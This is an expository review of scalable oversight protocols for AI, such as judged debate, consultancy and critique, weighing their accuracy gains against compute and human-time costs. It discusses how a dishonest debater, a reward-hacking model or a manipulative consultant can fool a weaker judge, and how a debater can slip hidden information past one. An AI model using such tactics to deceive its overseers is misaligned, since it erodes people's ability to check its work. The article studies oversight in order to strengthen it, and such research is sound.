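# Do elaborate AI oversight protocols beat simple baselines once costs are counted?

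## Overseers, stronger models and the protocols proposed to help

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at the task than its supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a typical case with two of Google's language models and ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles whose answer is a grid that must be right in every cell. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent of the 120 puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 percent. Flash then saw a puzzle with a grid proposed by Pro and had to say whether the grid was correct. Solving the puzzle itself would seldom help Flash, because it fails seven times in eight. Accepting every grid would not work either, because Pro gets more than a third of the puzzles wrong.

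Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the ability to supply reliable labels, rewards or critiques to models even after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that the overseer should do this with substantially fewer resources. The resources a method uses are therefore part of the problem, and a method that helps the overseer may still be a poor choice if a simpler one would have helped as much with the same resources.

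The judge is the overseer, either a person or a model, that gives the verdict. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for which models produce text, in what order, and how the judge turns that text into a verdict or a reward. A baseline is the simpler method that researchers compare a protocol against.

Testing an oversight protocol requires someone who knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues build on Cotra's idea of sandwiching. They choose tasks on which a model is more able than the non-experts who supervise it but less able than the experts who grade the final result. An answer key can replace the experts. In the puzzle study and several others, a weaker model also replaces the non-experts.

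### The protocols

The best-known protocol is judged debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out as a game:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits by helping its opponent.

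Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the final point in dispute, rather than all the merits of both places. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such exchanges, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

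Experimenters usually change the rules of debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assign the two debaters opposite answers, so that one always has to defend a falsehood, and let them argue for three rounds. In their open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would choose itself and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues loosen the rules further by having a proposer produce its own solution and letting a critic decide whether to agree.

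Critique is a shorter version of this last form. The proposer answers, the critic looks for faults, and the judge reads both, with no reply from the proposer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and may have to take questions from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the method to 2023 work by Michael and colleagues and observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the judge's position. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses the adviser's answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would give anyway. A judge who always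 believes the adviser scores 50 percent under the assigned form, however able the adviser, but matches the adviser's accuracy under the open form. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, such a judge would have scored 88 percent under the open form on questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84 percent on text questions with nothing hidden, and 71 percent on questions with images. Double consultancy uses two advisers who do not respond to each other, which lets researchers separate the value of having a second adviser from the value of an exchange between them.

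Market making, which Hubinger proposed in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*, also uses two models but gives them different jobs. One predicts what the judge will finally believe, and the other produces the argument that would move the judge furthest from that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

In recursive schemes, each round of AI help is built using the previous one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to imitate the result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to evaluation and calls it recursive reward modeling. To train a model to write novels, for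 instance, someone first trains assistants that summarize plots and check the prose, then uses their reports to grade the model's writing. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) presents a later variant in which the overseer assesses critiques of critiques.

Multi-agent debate is a different method from judged debate, despite the shared name. Several copies of a model read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. There is no separate judge, and no copy is weaker than the others. Kenton and colleagues list its uses as translation, text assessment, mathematical reasoning and factual accuracy. In each, the goal is a better answer from the group, whereas judged debate is meant to help a judge who could not have produced the answer reach a better verdict. The methods differ enough in purpose and structure that evidence for either is at most indirect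 evidence for the other.

### The simple alternatives

Against these protocols stand several methods that need few rules or none.

- Judge alone: the judge answers the question with no help from the stronger model. Some papers call this direct question answering, or the naive judge. Where the task is to mark a proposed answer, as with the puzzles, the nearest equivalent shows the judge that answer without any argument for it.
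- Deference: the judge accepts whatever the stronger model answers.
- Majority vote, also called self-consistency: a model answers the same question several times independently, and the most common answer stands.
- Best-of-n: a model produces n answers, and the one that the judge scores highest stands. This can rescue a correct answer that appeared only once, which a majority vote would discard, but it depends on the judge's scoring.
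- One critique: the judge reads a single list of faults and decides.
- One stronger judge: the money that would have paid for the protocol pays for a more capable model in the judge's seat.

Best-of-n can also be used within a debate, which is easy to confuse with its use as a baseline. Kenton and colleagues let each debater draft four arguments and submit the one that a model rates most persuasive. This sampling adds to the cost of the debate.

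Deferring to the stronger model is a hard baseline to beat. If the model is right 84 percent of the time, replacing its answers with the verdicts of a judge who is right 80 percent of the time lowers accuracy. But deference provides no supervision. It catches no errors, and it is useless as a source of training rewards because it rewards every answer equally.

A matched-budget comparison gives both methods the same amount of some stated resource, such as generated text or a human judge's time. A debate with two speakers and three rounds produces six speeches before the judge begins to read. A model could instead use that much text to give several more independent answers.

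### Why theory expects more from debate

Irving and colleagues argued for debate by analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and considered which questions H could settle.

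H can settle the problems in the class P alone. If an adviser gives it a single proof, it can also settle those in NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check even if it is very hard to find. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods for finding such a trip can take exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. The answer to question q is yes if there is some proof x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x).

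Adding an opponent changes the formula to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), because the first debater's x must now convince the judge whatever the reply y. Each further move adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that can be expressed this way make up PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe that it is far larger. *AI safety via debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play by both debaters produces the right answer.

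Counting primes shows how this can work. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100. No judge can test all of those roughly 10^30 numbers. Alice states the count for the whole range and for the lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the halves must be false, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds, the disputed range is a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Alice can be sure of winning only by giving the true total at the start. The full justification is an enormous tree of claims, but the judge needs to see only one path through it, because each opponent picks the branch most damaging to the other.

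Two later papers strengthened the argument. The original version assumed that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the transcript the judge has to read. For a computation of a million elementary logic steps, one debater writes down the result of every step, the other points to one they dispute, and the judge needs about 23 bits: 20 to learn which step is disputed and three to check it. The first debater still has to write out all million results, so the protocol reduces only the judge's work.

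Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". In the theorem, the designer can choose a judge to fit the problem, and that judge never errs. But people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and the 2018 paper leaves open whether human judges are good enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. The effect of debate also varies between model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.85 to 90.40 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, although the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

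The debaters are a second source of doubt. No practical system can play optimally, and Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees cover only debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist without any training process finding it. They treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides. For some problems, a learner can make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k false verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, k false labels lead to little more than k mistakes when k is large. On this analysis, a judge's occasional errors do far more damage in debate than in conventional training.

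Holland and colleagues show that, even when the verdict is correct, a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and can use that freedom to convey other things to the judge without risking its win.

### Training a model on verdicts

Researchers proposed most of these protocols as ways of training models, although many experiments only prompt already trained models to play the roles. Training on a judge's verdicts means turning each verdict into a number, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from another model acting as judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from checking the answer against a known correct one. Christiano and colleagues similarly distinguished in 2018 between "algorithmic" training signals, such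 as the result of a game of Go, and human ones. They also pointed to tasks, such as economic policy, for which neither kind is available.

The protocols are for work whose quality no program can check, such as the design of scientific experiments. Where RLVR is possible, a debate isn't needed to produce the reward. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless chose code and puzzles so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. They treat the idea that their results extend to less checkable work as an untested hypothesis.

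A judge's mistakes also do more harm during training than when a researcher prompts a finished model. With a finished model, a mistaken verdict spoils one result. During training, the model learns from the verdict and may learn to seek out such mistakes, a failure known as judge hacking. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent learned from a fixed reward model. The agent's score according to that model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Elasky and colleagues add that approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward.

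How often a debate must be run also depends on whether it is used to train a model or to check its answers. Irving and colleagues point out that a model trained through debate can simply state its answer once training is over, with no opponent or judge. Using debate to check answers after deployment requires a new debate each time.

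## What an oversight protocol costs

A debate uses several resources, which are measured in different units. The strong model writes text, the judge reads it and writes a verdict, a person may spend several minutes on the debate, and someone waits for the result. Training and wrong verdicts add further costs. Providers bill for text in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One protocol can use fewer tokens than another but take more human time.

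### The separate costs

Text from the strong model is usually the largest machine cost, and the transcript shows only part of that text. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters reasoned privately before each speech, and the judge saw only the speech. The user pays for the private reasoning too. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared models that reason at length before answering with models that do not, using the hardest questions of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

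The judge's tokens are cheaper, but some designs multiply them. Model judges often favor an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues recommended showing each question twice with the answers swapped, which doubles the cost of judging. Kenton and colleagues tried this, found no significant change in average accuracy, and concluded that randomizing the order is enough.

When the judge is a person, their time matters more than token use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limited each debater to three turns of at most 100 words, to keep the judges' attention.

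Delay depends on how many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Nine independent votes can run in parallel and take no longer than one. A three-round debate takes three sequential steps before the verdict if both sides speak at once, and six if they take turns. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two styles.

Training on debates takes more steps and more engineering. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both proposer and critic. To keep the two-player training stable, they used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the rest trained it to criticize. Using separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory needed. The team also had to find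 a word limit for the critic, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

The last cost is that of a wrong verdict, which is separate from the computing bill and can exceed it. In Zellinger and Thomson's illustrative figures, an error in a product search might cost a shop a dollar, and an error in a medical note might cost a hospital more than a hundred.

### A worked example

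The prices in this example are invented. Every speech, critique and verdict is 300 tokens long. Each token costs one unit if the judge writes it and ten if the strong model does. Reading is free for now.

| Method | Strong-model tokens written | Judge tokens written | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Majority vote over nine judge answers | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| One critique, then a verdict | 300 | 300 | 3,300 |
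| Three-round debate, then a verdict | 1,800 | 300 | 18,300 |

The debate costs 61 times as much as the judge alone and five and a half times as much as one critique. The strong model's speeches account for 98 percent of the debate's cost, so a cheaper judge would save almost nothing. If both models cost the same per token, the debate would cost only seven times as much as the judge alone.

As a debate gets longer, reading grows faster than writing because each debater has to reread everything said so far. Suppose both sides speak at once in each of R rounds. In round r, each debater reads the 2(r − 1) speeches from earlier rounds. In total, they write 2R speeches and read 2R(R − 1), so the rereading grows with the square of the number of rounds. At 300 tokens per speech, they write 1,800 tokens and reread 3,600 in three rounds, while in ten rounds they write 6,000 and reread 54,000. Providers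 generally charge less for reading than for writing, and a system can store the processed transcript between turns, so rereading adds little to the cost of a short debate, but it can become the main cost of a long one.

A human judge reads the 1,800 tokens only once. This takes five to six minutes, assuming three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 225 to 270 words a minute, and costs five to six dollars at 60 dollars an hour. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of asking a leading reasoning model one question in 2025 at one to ten cents, so a human verdict on a debate costs as much as dozens or hundreds of such questions. When the judge is human, the transcript's length affects the cost mainly through reading time.

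### Weighing cost against accuracy

The usual way to compare methods that differ in cost and accuracy is to plot one against the other. A method is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose one critique leaves an error rate of 12 percent and the debate leaves 10 percent. Both are on the frontier, since the critique is cheaper and the debate is more accurate. If nine votes left an error rate of 11 percent, the critique would no longer be on the frontier, because the votes would be both cheaper and more accurate.

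Most methods can be run on a larger or smaller budget, so a curve describes them better than a single point. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, plots score against the money, time or tokens spent. It converts human and machine spending to a common unit before comparing them, and it typically draws the curves for AI agents flattening sooner than those for people. If two methods' curves cross, which method is better depends on the budget.

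A frontier does not say which of its methods to choose. For that, Zellinger and Thomson add up the expected cost of each answer:

total cost = C + λ_L × L + λ_E × e

Here C is the price of producing the answer, L is the delay and e is the error rate. The two λs are what the user would pay to avoid a second of delay and to avoid one error. The break-even rule, which leaves delay aside, is that a method that costs ΔC more and lowers the error rate by Δe is worth having when an error costs more than ΔC / Δe.

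In the example, debate costs 15,000 units more per verdict than one critique and prevents two more errors per hundred verdicts. It is therefore worth the extra cost only if a wrong verdict costs more than 15,000 / 0.02 = 750,000 units, or 2,500 times the price of asking the judge alone. If judge tokens cost a dollar per million, 750,000 units are 75 cents, and few people would set up an oversight protocol for work where mistakes cost less than that.

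A human judge needs about four to five more minutes to read the debate than the critique, because the debate has five more speeches. At a dollar a minute, that raises the break-even price of an error to between 210 and 250 dollars. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that an error in medical diagnosis costs 333 dollars, based on malpractice payouts and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. By that estimate, a human-judged debate would only just pay for itself in medical diagnosis, where mistakes are serious.

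The rule is also very sensitive to the error rates. If the debate removes one error in a hundred instead of two, both thresholds double, and if it removes none, it isn't justified however harmful an error is. The debate also has to be compared with the best alternative use of the same budget, not just with a single critique, because 18,300 units would also cover five critiques with a verdict on each, or 61 answers from the judge. Where approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it does in training, the rule has to weight the two kinds of error separately.

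Erol and colleagues proposed a seemingly simpler measure in 2025, cost divided by accuracy, on the grounds that a model with accuracy a needs 1/a attempts on average to get an answer right. Zellinger and Thomson object that attempts at the same question are not independent, so repeating them may never produce a correct answer. The ratio also leaves out the cost of an error. In the example, it is 3,750 for the critique and about 20,300 for the debate, so the critique ranks better whether a mistake costs a cent or a million dollars.

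The researchers recommend using the most powerful model available for any meaningful human task, because errors cost so much more than computing. This advice is based on experiments with mathematics questions, and it assumes access to a more powerful model that can be trusted, which an overseer lacks. Their finding about cascades applies better to oversight. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one when its confidence is low. When delay was ignored, the large model alone usually did better once an error cost more than ten cents. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed poorly by itself but was the best at recognizing its own mistakes.

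An overseer could also call for a debate only when the judge is unsure. If that happened in one case out of five, the average cost would fall from 18,300 units to 3,960. The saving would be worthwhile only if the judge were unsure mostly in cases it would otherwise get wrong.

### The 2024 dispute over compute

Few oversight experiments report their costs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) remarked in the newsletter issue *AI #72* that the study by Kenton and colleagues left out compute costs, although these seemed to be "the central thing you are doing". He passed on estimates from the model Claude that consultancy would cost 6 to 8 times as much as asking the judge directly, debate 8 to 10 times, and the open versions of both 7 to 11 times. Giving the judge the source text would cost only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much. These estimates assumed that all the models cost the same. Best-of-n sampling would multiply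 the figures by n, and the higher price of the stronger models would multiply them again.

The estimates are plausible. At equal prices, the invented debate costs seven times as much as the judge alone, even without counting the cost of reading. With four drafts of every speech, as in the study, the debate costs 72,300 units at the example's prices, or 241 times as much as the judge alone.

The study's own results strengthen the objection. Kenton and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy when they cut the debate from three rounds to one or, separately, from four drafts to one. A debate with one round and one draft would use 6,300 units, so most of the units used in the main experiments brought no gain in accuracy that the researchers could detect.

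Zachary Kenton, the study's first author, replied that the relevant cost was that of fine-tuning, not the one Mowshowitz had counted. He said debate was meant for use in training, where the cost is spread over all later use of the model. A user would then typically draw a single answer, as Irving and colleagues had envisaged in 2018, and run the full debate only for purposes such as monitoring. According to Kenton, the experiments only prompted finished models because that was a cheap way to learn which set-ups deserved a training run. He expected to be able to estimate the cost of fine-tuning better after the next project.

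The overhead of training with debate is small per answer if the model is used heavily. Suppose training takes 100,000 debates, each using 15,000 units more than a critique would. The extra 1.5 billion units come to 1,500 per answer if the model gives a million answers, and 1.5 if it gives a billion. A general assistant would easily give enough answers to make the overhead small, but a specialized model that its developer retrains every few months might not. Human judges would make the overhead much harder to spread, since reading 100,000 debates would take them more than 8,000 hours.

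However, every other training method spreads its cost in the same way. A developer who rewards the model based on a single critique or a stronger judge's verdict also pays once and benefits for as long as the model is in use. Kenton's point addresses the complaint that debate makes each answer expensive, but it does not show that debate is a better use of a training budget than a cheaper source of rewards.

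Drawing a single answer is safe only if training has made that answer reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found some evidence that training can help when they scored the proposer's solutions without regard to the verdict. At its best, the debate-trained model solved 74.7 percent of new mathematics problems, compared with 72.6 percent for a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone. Part of the benefit of debate training therefore remains when no critic is present. But about a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and a user who draws only one answer has no way to catch these errors.

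Some theorists expect the debate to continue after training. One is Jonah Brown-Cohen, who also co-wrote the study that Kenton was defending. In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, he and his colleagues write that the protocol still runs when the model is in use, but without human feedback. The system accepts the first model's answer unless the opponent points to a flaw. At least one opponent must therefore read every answer, which costs about as much as one critique.

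The 2026 training study lists the added costs of debate in its discussion but does not estimate the total. Mowshowitz's multiples are a fair guide to the cost of using debate to check answers, but a poor guide to the cost of training a widely used model with it.

Mowshowitz also questioned what the experiment could show. He argued that because nobody suspected the strong model of deception, a weak judge could be expected to do best by deferring to it, a strategy that fails badly where oversight matters most. Kenton replied that a judge should in principle be able to do better than trusting the model, even when the model is honest, and that the results on this were mixed.

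### How theory counts cost

The main aim of debate theory is to reduce the need for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a debate by the debaters' computing time, the judge's computing time, and the number of times the judge has to consult human opinion. In a doubly efficient debate, the honest debater's work must stay polynomial, the judge's time must grow no faster than linearly with the size of the problem, and the number of human judgments must grow more slowly than linearly or not at all. For a computation of T steps, one of their protocols needs on the order of T log T steps from each debater and a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is.

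That result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second protocol doesn't need this assumption. In the paper's example, one model reviews studies on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, estimating that three quarters of human raters would call it methodologically flawed. The other model disputes this step. The judge asks human raters only whether that study is flawed, so nobody has to check the rest of the review. The first model wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

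The number of raters needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final result reacts to small shifts in human opinion. If K doesn't change as the task gets longer, neither does the number of human judgments, but that number can still be large. Taken literally, the figures in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step when K is 1. These figures were chosen to make the proof work, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, so they are not a forecast. The theorem shows how the number of judgments grows, but not whether collecting them would be practical.

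Debate query complexity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures only how much the judge must read. It is the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge needs at least about log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a small multiple of log n is enough for essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

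The measure deliberately excludes the length of the transcript. A debater who writes out a million-step computation produces at least a million tokens. At $10 per million strong-model tokens, that costs at least $10, the same as ten minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. No one could check a million steps in ten minutes, so paying for machine text to save human attention is worthwhile. This assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads each bit correctly. The paper lists as an open question whether debates between real language models would save anything like as much human time.

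A dishonest debater can also quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take the honest debater an exponential amount of work to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, was designed to address it. According to a summary by Holland and colleagues, the protocol lets the honest side win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's if the problem being debated is stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts do not change the answer to the whole. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that covers the same problems and is simpler to run and analyze.

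Other theorists are trying to do without the second debater. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued for competition because, they said, the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation relies on human judgment as a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless presents doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for such computations. For any task that such a protocol can handle, adding a second debater would need a separate justification.

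## What an oversight protocol is meant to improve

The break-even rule depends on how many errors a protocol prevents, but researchers do not all count the same errors. Most count the judge's wrong verdicts. Others count the stronger model's wrong answers or estimate what a model would gain by lying. A protocol can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

### Judge accuracy and its corrections

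Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Kenton and colleagues used it in 2024 as a proxy for the quality of the training signal a protocol would give. Their judge chose between two answers, one of them correct, so random guessing would score 50 percent on average. In other experiments, the judge accepts or rejects a single proposed answer. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a judge that accepted every grid would score 62.5 percent.

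The measures that correct for this use four counts. TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP the wrong answers it accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FN the correct answers it rejects. Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the total. Macro-F1 computes one score for the correct answers and one for the wrong answers, then averages them:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

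Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because accuracy rewards a judge that falls back on one verdict, and a lone adviser tends to push judges toward agreement. For their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It falls if the judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh. The team defined reward hacking as a decline in the coefficient during training.

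*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a simpler quantity, Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to (J + 1) / 2.

These measures can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose three judges each assess 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Two guess at random, and the third has a little information but accepts nearly every answer.

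| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "correct" half the time | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guesses "correct" 90% of the time | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Slightly informed, very lenient | 95 | 85 | 55% | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The two guessers have no information, but their macro-F1 scores differ by ten points. The coin-flipper even scores higher than the only judge with any information. If a lone adviser makes judges more inclined to agree and a critic makes them less so, debate could score higher on macro-F1 without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

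A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the study by Elasky and colleagues. The researchers agreed that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge says "correct" but defended their result. They said accuracy has the opposite bias when most answers are right, since a judge who accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would score 60.8 percent on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1. They then calculated the scores of random judges that accepted answers as often as the real ones did. On one coding pair, the random judges scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so leniency explained about one point of a 14-point gain. In the pairs where debate had helped, its advantage also remained when they used Youden's J.

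On the same coding pair, debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points but plain accuracy by only 7.6, because most of the answers were correct and debate helped mainly with the wrong ones. The break-even rule requires the 7.6-point figure, because plain accuracy reflects the errors that actually occur.

### When one kind of answer is rare

Collot and colleagues give an example in which the better judge depends on the measure used. Of 1,000 model responses, 83 break a safety rule. Judge A finds 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while Judge B finds 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy (90 percent against 85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). The Matthews coefficient, which the paper does not report for this case, works out to nearly the same value for both, 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B.

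The paper aims to compare how often different models break the rules, so it calls A the better judge. The difference between the rates a judge reports for two models is J times the true difference, so a judge with a higher J makes real differences easier to see. For someone who has to act on each verdict, A is preferable if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms.

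The Matthews coefficient also depends on the share of answers that are correct, so it can change as a model improves during training even if the judge does not. A judge who always accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.60 when half the answers are correct, but 0.41 when nine tenths are. Such a drop could be mistaken for reward hacking. It is unlikely to have misled Kenton and colleagues, because their proposer's accuracy ranged roughly from 65 to 75 percent, and over that range the same judge's coefficient would fall only from 0.58 to 0.54. In their run without a critic, the coefficient fell even though the proposer's accuracy eventually declined, which by itself would have raised the coefficient.

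### The case against judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to judge accuracy on more basic grounds. Their argument has four steps:

1. Today's models mostly argue for the right answer when they are free to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90 percent of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems.
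2. A judge who believes whatever the model says is therefore right more than 90 percent of the time, which is better than a weak judge is likely to do under any protocol that requires it to think.
3. Such a judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the model loses nothing by lying. Deference is the same as having no oversight.
4. A measure that ranks no oversight above real oversight is the wrong target.

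They also consider the usual baselines unfair. A judge working alone may have less information than one who hears a debate. In assigned consultancy, the judge hears only one side, which is the wrong one half the time, so beating that baseline mostly shows that hearing both sides is better.

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), where "agent" means the stronger model in whatever role the protocol gives it. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one:

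ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who had to pick the likelier answer would side with the agent in both runs and be right in only one. The ASD is still positive, because the agent scores higher when it tells the truth. If the judge always believes the agent completely, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

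When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent is on. The two probabilities therefore add up to one, and the ASD measures only how strongly the judge favors the truth. The same is true when a judge works alone, so the new measure matters mainly for protocols in which the judge hears one side.

### The test on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, each paired with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. The only judge was GPT-4o mini, which had no calculator. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

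They tested debate, consultancy, the judge alone and a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and reports a probability. It stands in for ordinary training on human feedback. Unlike Propaganda, consultancy lets the judge ask questions.

The experiment used Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. The printed formula for that version simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), so its values range from −2 to 2.

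| Protocol | ASD | Implied p_true − p_false |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate performed best, and neither the number of turns nor the speaking order made a significant difference. By the printed formula, simultaneous debate modestly raised the average probability on the right answer, from about 81 percent for the judge alone to 85 or 86 percent. With 100 questions and one judge, that gain is suggestive at best, and the researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The calculator probably helped little, because the instructions for writing wrong answers called for conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic ones.

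The shortfall for consultancy is much larger, and the paper attributes it to the judge's questions, which seem to give the agent more chances to manipulate the judge. But the agents' different instructions could also explain the gap. The consultants' prompt said that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the Propaganda agents had the debaters' prompt, which did not say this.

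The team also tested whether the incentive to be truthful grows as agents become more persuasive. It grew under debate and Propaganda, with a steeper fitted slope under Propaganda, but showed no clear trend under consultancy. The test used only five agents, so it provides little evidence about much stronger models.

### Objections to the new measure

The agent score difference (ASD) requires models that will argue for false answers and do it well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate misaligned behavior reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues had noted earlier that their debaters were trained to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side. Clumsy lies inflate the ASD. For example, if the judge believes the truth with probability 0.8 and a clumsy lie with probability 0.3, the ASD is 0.98. If a model trained to persuade raised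 the second probability to 0.7, the ASD would fall to 0.13 under the same protocol.

The average ASD can also be high when a protocol rewards lying on some questions. If the ASD is 1 on ninety questions and −1 on ten, the average is 0.8, but training would push the model toward false answers on the ten. The researchers suggest looking at the worst cases in future work.

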